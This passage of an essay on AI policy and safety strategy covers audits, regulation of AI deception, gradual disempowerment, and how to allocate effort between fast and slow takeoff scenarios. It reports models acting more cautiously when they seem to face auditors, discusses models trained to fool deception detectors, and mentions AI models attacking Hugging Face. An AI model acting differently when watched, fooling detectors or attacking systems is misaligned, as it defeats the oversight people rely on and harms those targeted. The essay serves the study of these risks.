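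The models themselves may behave differently with auditors. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo therefore wants to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples won't reveal a new kind of problem before it happens.

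The audits in the Illinois law will check whether companies follow their own standards, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work*, so a company with low standards could pass even a perfect audit. Companies also choose their assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make them less afraid of losing a client. For now, auditors can probably catch a company that ignores its own promises. That would help a lot if alignment is easy, but much less if models can hide their faults from the auditors.

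### Barnett's forecast, three years on

Barnett's forecast, a 60 to 90 percent chance of sensible American rules on AI deception before 2035, is precise enough to score. In 2023 Barnett, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, suggested several methods that such rules might require:

- testing the model rigorously in a simulation
- making it "drunk" by altering its internal numbers, then questioning it
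- asking a separate "lie detector" model to judge its answers
- looking for hidden motives in its internal workings
- making many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one will expose the others

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had told Barnett he thought governments would not adopt "any kind of eval system that's robust to deceptive alignment." An eval is a test of a model, and a deceptively aligned model behaves well only to avoid correction or win trust. Habryka's standard is much harder to meet than Barnett's, because a sensible test may still fail to detect such a model.

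| Part of the forecast | American law in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rules for the most powerful models | Laws in three states, none at federal level |
| A duty to deal with deception | California makes large developers explain how they manage the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| Sensible tests for deception | None specified; companies choose their own |
| Tests that a deceptive model couldn't beat | None |

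The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws of California, New York and Illinois are about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. So the forecast hasn't come true by Barnett's own standard, but it has eight years left.

If the chance of such rules were the same every year, someone who started at 75 percent should now be at about 63 percent, because three of the eleven years have passed without them. But Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI improved, so more of the probability falls in later years and the estimate should drop less. The new federal bills also make the forecast more likely to come true. In February 2026, before Mythos or the attack on Hugging Face, traders on a prediction market put the probability at 82 percent for a very similar question, according to Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of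 2025?*.

Both men could be right. Congress might require simulated tests and lie detectors in 2030, and a model that recognised the tests might still pass them. Transluce's results make that possibility more worrying than it was in 2023. Regulators could adjust as evidence accumulates, as Barnett expected, but they would need to do it within months. If each revision takes as long as the first laws did, the models will have changed several times before the new tests apply.

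### Rules that do harm

Barnett worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about a lack of rules. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties. The law banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people who copied nothing unlawfully. Some critics believe this discouraged research on cryptography around the world and made computer systems less secure, while doing little to reduce piracy.

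A rule on AI deception could backfire too. Suppose a law allowed a company to release a model only if a detector found deception in fewer than one in a thousand answers. The company could train the model until it passed. That training might remove the deception or teach the model to fool the detector, and the regulator couldn't tell which from the test result. The regulator would do better to keep some tests secret and forbid companies to train against them.

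Lawmakers can also do harm by replacing stronger rules with weaker ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He also feared that a weak law would use up Congress's interest in AI legislation and prevent a stronger one. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

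In both cases, critics found the fault before Congress voted on anything. This is encouraging, and it suggests that fast lawmaking is safer when many informed people read the drafts.

### Could the change be too slow to notice?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any sudden AI takeover. Governments, companies and culture have served people fairly well partly because they depended on human participation. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI does the work, fights the wars and produces most of the culture, the people in charge will have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

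Each step may be sensible by itself. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that refuses to use AI falls behind its rivals. The changes can also reinforce each other, for instance when companies that hardly employ anyone use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. If people lost 3 percent of their remaining influence every year, no single year would look like an emergency, but after 25 years they would have lost more than half of their influence.

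This is a difficult case for Schubert's argument, because sleepwalk bias concerns disasters people can see coming. There might be no warning shot, and by the time people wanted to respond, the institutions they needed might no longer depend on them. Alignment tests wouldn't help much either, since every AI system could be doing what its owner asked.

But people would probably notice much of the process. They care a lot about losing their jobs, and they have already voted against data centres because of their electricity bills. Voters could also act while they still have power, for example by voting to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. That would protect their incomes, though a government that doesn't need its citizens' work could later stop the payments. The strongest evidence against Kulveit and colleagues would be a country that automated much of its economy and whose government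 still had to listen to voters, but no country has automated that much yet.

### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about speed. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI affects the world mainly when people put it to use, which happens slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They had compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as judging whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. Hospitals had good reason to be cautious, because one tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases. If AI spreads this slowly, delaying a law by 18 months matters little.

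The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disagreed the same year in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to buy an official AI system, but in one study 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this reply, noting that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

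The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption inside AI companies, where few rules slow it down. The group expected AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, which would produce far more capable systems before the rest of society had adapted to the old ones.

The two sides have since moved somewhat closer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which could mean that humans keep doing much of the research. *TasteVal* is some evidence against this last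 point, because its tasks were open-ended and the AI still chose experiments more efficiently than the experts.

Slow adoption protects people less from loss of control than from most other harms. OpenAI hadn't released most of the models that attacked Hugging Face, so hospitals and banks being slow to adopt AI gave nobody more time to prevent the attack. But Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion. This is an example of resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from AI's harms, which Kapoor and colleagues consider the most neglected defence against them. A hospital or bank can strengthen its defences without waiting for Congress or for a solution to alignment.

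## How should the answer change where safety effort goes?

Someone who wants to make AI safer has to ask how likely each future is and how much her own work would change it. She may achieve little by preparing for the most likely future if thousands of other people are already preparing for it.

### The case for preparing for a fast takeoff

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) gives the expected value of one more unit of work on a problem as *v* = *p* × *m*. Here *p* is the probability that people will face the problem, and *m*, a person's marginal influence, is the chance that the extra unit solves it.

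Marginal influence usually falls as more people work on a problem. Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the benefits of working on it should often grow with the logarithm of the work. Suppose a problem is as likely to need between 100 and 1,000 person-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. The 900 person-years that take the total from 100 to 1,000 then raise the chance of success as much as the next 9,000 do. With logarithmic returns, *m* is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work people will do before they need the solution.

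Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) mostly argued for leaving technical research until later. People who study a distant danger may pick the wrong one, or do work that others would have done anyway with better tools. Ord thought such research could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and preferred to use the early years to recruit people and work out priorities. But he later added a note crediting Cotton-Barratt with a major reason to start early. If the danger arrives soon, few people will have worked on it, so each of them will matter more.

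Cotton-Barratt and Ord applied this reasoning to takeoff speed in an article. They expected a slow takeoff to worry society at least as much as climate change does, which might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as before. They concluded that technical researchers should generally prepare for a fast takeoff, since far fewer people would have time to help with one.

They did not extend this advice to broader strategy, because strategic choices can change how likely a fast takeoff is. For example, an AI modelled on the human brain might be especially hard to understand and control, which is a reason not to build one if takeoff will be fast anyway. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be slower at redesigning itself, so building one could make a fast takeoff less likely.

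Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper covers a related choice, whether to work on safety for AI that arrives within 20 years or for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that it would leave a tenth as much total work, and that present research would be 1.5 times as relevant to it. Multiplying 0.22 by 10 and by 1.5 makes work on early AI about three times as valuable. If work done now attracts more people later, however, work on later AI becomes about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Individual estimates varied widely, with one colleague estimating that later AI would receive 1.4 times as much work and another estimating 30 times.

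### A worked example

Suppose a slow takeoff has a probability of 0.7 and a fast one 0.3. Other people will supply 10,000 person-years of safety work in the slow case and 1,000 in the fast case. Dividing each probability by the work supplied gives the value of one more person-year:

| | Probability | Work by others | Score, in units of 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 0.7 | 10,000 person-years | 0.7 |
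| Fast takeoff | 0.3 | 1,000 person-years | 3.0 |

Preparing for a fast takeoff scores about four times higher, although a slow one is more than twice as likely.

This assumes that institutions are certain to respond to a slow takeoff. Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that they don't, which would leave only 1,000 person-years there too. The score for a slow takeoff becomes

0.7 × (0.6/10,000 + 0.4/1,000) = 3.2/10,000.

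That is slightly more than 3.0, so the argument for concentrating on a fast takeoff fails.

An extra person-year does ten times as much good when others supply 1,000 as when they supply 10,000, so the score for a slow takeoff should average the influence in each case rather than the amounts of work. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about his own formula. Averaging the influence gives a score of 3.2, of which 2.8 comes from the case in which institutions don't respond. Averaging the work first gives 6,400 person-years and a score of only 1.1, which leaves the fast takeoff well ahead.

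With these numbers, the two scores are equal when the chance of no response is 37 percent. If a failure to respond left only 100 person-years of work, they would be equal at just over 3 percent. So even if institutions will probably act, it can still be a mistake to leave a slow takeoff to them.

The scores also change as people act on them, because each person-year spent preparing for either a slow or a fast takeoff makes the next one spent on it less valuable. Suppose a funder can pay for 1,000 more person-years. If institutions are certain to respond, she should spend them all on preparing for a fast takeoff. If there is a 40 percent chance that institutions won't respond, she should spend about 600 on preparing for a slow takeoff and 400 on a fast one.

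These results depend on logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt warns that a different assumption could substantially change his conclusions. If marginal influence falls with the square root of the work supplied, a fast takeoff leads by only about 1.4 to 1 when institutions are certain to respond. With the 40 percent chance that they don't respond, the slow case leads by about the same margin. Small political campaigns may not have diminishing returns at all, since ten lobbyists can fail completely where a hundred would get a law passed.

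### How much can an extra person achieve?

So far we have assumed that a person-year is equally useful on every problem, apart from the effect of crowding. But some problems are more tractable, meaning that the same proportional increase in work solves a larger share of the problem. The table therefore multiplies each score by how effective work on that problem is.

| Assumption about effectiveness | Fast takeoff | Slow, response certain | Slow, 40% chance of no response |
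|---|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | 3.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Half as much in a fast takeoff | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| A fifth as much in a fast takeoff | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Half as much where institutions don't respond | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Half as much in both of those cases | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Preparing for a fast takeoff could well be less effective than preparing for a slow one, because researchers have to guess what the dangerous system will look like and may have no time to correct a wrong guess. In a slow takeoff, they can study weaker predecessors of that system.

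The fourth row is the best reply to the worked example. If institutions ignore the danger, they may also ignore the research. A new way to detect deception helps little if companies won't pay to run it and no regulator makes them. Someone who expects this should either prepare for a fast takeoff after all or try to make institutions more willing to listen.

Cotton-Barratt expected differences in difficulty to matter less than differences in crowding. If one problem's difficulty could lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude and another's within three, doubling the work is only twice as likely to solve the second problem as the first. This assumes people are very unsure how hard both problems are, so it would not hold for someone with good evidence that alignment is nearly impossible in a fast takeoff.

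### Now or later?

Later writers have mostly argued about when powerful AI will arrive rather than how fast it will take off, but the calculation is much the same. In the newsletter Multiplier, Trevor Levin considers a student who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy and then be 40 percent more effective until 2036. He assumes that 15 percent of the important decisions about AI fall before 2029 and 45 percent between 2029 and 2036. The student would give up 15 points of influence and gain 40 percent of 45, which is 18, so the degree is narrowly worth taking.

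Levin then supposes that a person has three times as much influence before 2029 as after, partly because world leaders and many others will join in later. By taking the degree, the student would now give up 45 points to gain 18, so she should start work at once. Levin says his multiplier may be completely wrong, and the decision is very sensitive to it. The degree stops being worthwhile once early influence is more than 1.2 times later influence. If governments never take up the problem, it will stay neglected in the later years, and she may regret skipping the degree.

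*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on 2027, because that scenario leaves little time to train anyone else. Funders should focus closer to 2035, because it takes years to build organisations that can spend billions of dollars well. Forethought also expects that if automation comes later, takeoff will be slower and governments will help more. That would make extra work on preventing AI takeover less valuable, but it would also make people more likely to survive to benefit from other improvements.

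Ord now thinks that nobody should plan around a single date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* he gives an 80 percent chance that AI will transform the world between 3 and 100 years from now. He urges governments to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that AI safety specialists may already be betting on it too heavily. For instance, a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book would keep about 80 percent of its expected value. Ord adds that early work is also worth more because few people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

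### Better rules or more pressure?

In 2023 Barnett advised people worried about AI not to work on problems that governments and companies would solve anyway. Since he expected a lot of regulation, he wanted them to work on making it well designed and based on good evidence, and he preferred careful expert advice to public campaigns. He also suggested looking for problems that would stay neglected, such as value drift, in which the aims of AI systems gradually move away from human ones even if the first systems were safe.

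This advice is attractive because improving other people's work stays valuable in a crowded field, where an extra researcher matters less. In the worked example, if better rules made the institutions' 10,000 person-years 1 percent more useful, the gain would equal about 14 person-years of preparing for a fast takeoff, even allowing for the 40 percent chance that institutions do nothing.

Barnett later went further, arguing in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that pushing for more AI regulation will probably overshoot, because society regulates most technologies too much and he struggles to name one it clearly regulates too little. AI now looks like a reasonable candidate for an underregulated technology, since not even California's disclosure rules covered the July attack on Hugging Face. A critic of Barnett's original advice drew the opposite lesson from 2023. People worried about AI had put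 great effort into that year's measures, so he thought they should do more of what had worked.

People who want to raise political will point out that companies often don't use the precautions researchers already know about. OpenAI's unmonitored training runs are an example. So they think a rule requiring companies to monitor would help more than another paper on monitoring.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much political will might matter. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent in the scenario with the most effort, a figure he has since raised to about 19 percent, and at 75 percent in the scenario with almost none. Yet he thinks people should mainly work on two scenarios in between, where AI companies' own leaders and staff have to do much of the work. Moving from the least effort to the most would greatly reduce the risk, but people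 may have little chance of making that happen.

In the worked example, lowering the chance of no response from 40 to 39 percent is worth about 55 person-years of preparing for a fast takeoff. A campaign that achieves this would be an excellent use of people's time if it needs 20 people for a year, but a poor one if it needs 200. Nobody has measured which number is closer to what it would take.

Barnett's worry about bad rules also affects whether a campaign is worthwhile. If it frightens legislators into hasty laws that make the institutions' work 10 percent less useful, it has to lower the chance of no response by almost three percentage points to offset that harm. Campaigners can reduce this risk by asking for a specific, well-drafted measure instead of simply raising alarm. This answers much of Barnett's objection and gives alarmed officials something to do.

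### Which advice survives not knowing?

Nobody can yet say how strongly institutions will respond, so it helps to see how each kind of work would fare in each case:

| Work | Slow takeoff, strong response | Slow takeoff, weak response | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the quality of rules | Very useful | Little to improve | Useful only if the rules exist beforehand |
| Raising political will | Mostly unnecessary | Very useful if it succeeds | Useful only if it succeeds beforehand |
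| Fixing faults that customers notice | Companies do it anyway | Companies mostly do it anyway | Some use |
| Containing models and finding hidden faults | Useful, since companies may neglect it | Very useful if companies adopt it | Very useful if it is ready in time |

Containment and the search for hidden faults are the most robust choices. A method that works equally well in both kinds of takeoff scores 6.2 (3.0 plus 3.2). It beats more specialised work even if making it general reduces its effectiveness by almost half.

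This research can also stay neglected when the wider field is crowded. Companies have good commercial reasons to make training cheaper, but less reason to study how people could check work too difficult for them to judge, or whether a model behaves well only while someone is watching. If only 500 of the 10,000 person-years in a slow takeoff go to such questions, a researcher who takes them up adds to 500 person-years of work rather than 10,000. So Barnett's advice to look for neglected problems holds even if his confidence in governments turns out to be misplaced. Hidden deception may be one of those problems, although he thought regulators would probably deal with it.

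His advice to prioritize improving rules over getting them adopted is less robust, because it helps only if governments adopt rules. Building political will has the opposite weakness, since it adds little if governments would have acted anyway. Someone who drafts a good law and also persuades legislators to pass it does useful work in either case. They would still need to start before a crisis, because a fast takeoff would leave no time for drafting or persuasion.

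Leaving a slow takeoff to the institutions is the least defensible advice. Schubert's warning about self-defeating optimism applies here, because the 10,000 person-years in the example may include people who would leave if they believed that others were dealing with the problem. A conditional forecast is less likely to encourage them to leave. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that decision-makers can also learn from such a forecast how much they could change by acting, which they can't learn from a single reassuring number.
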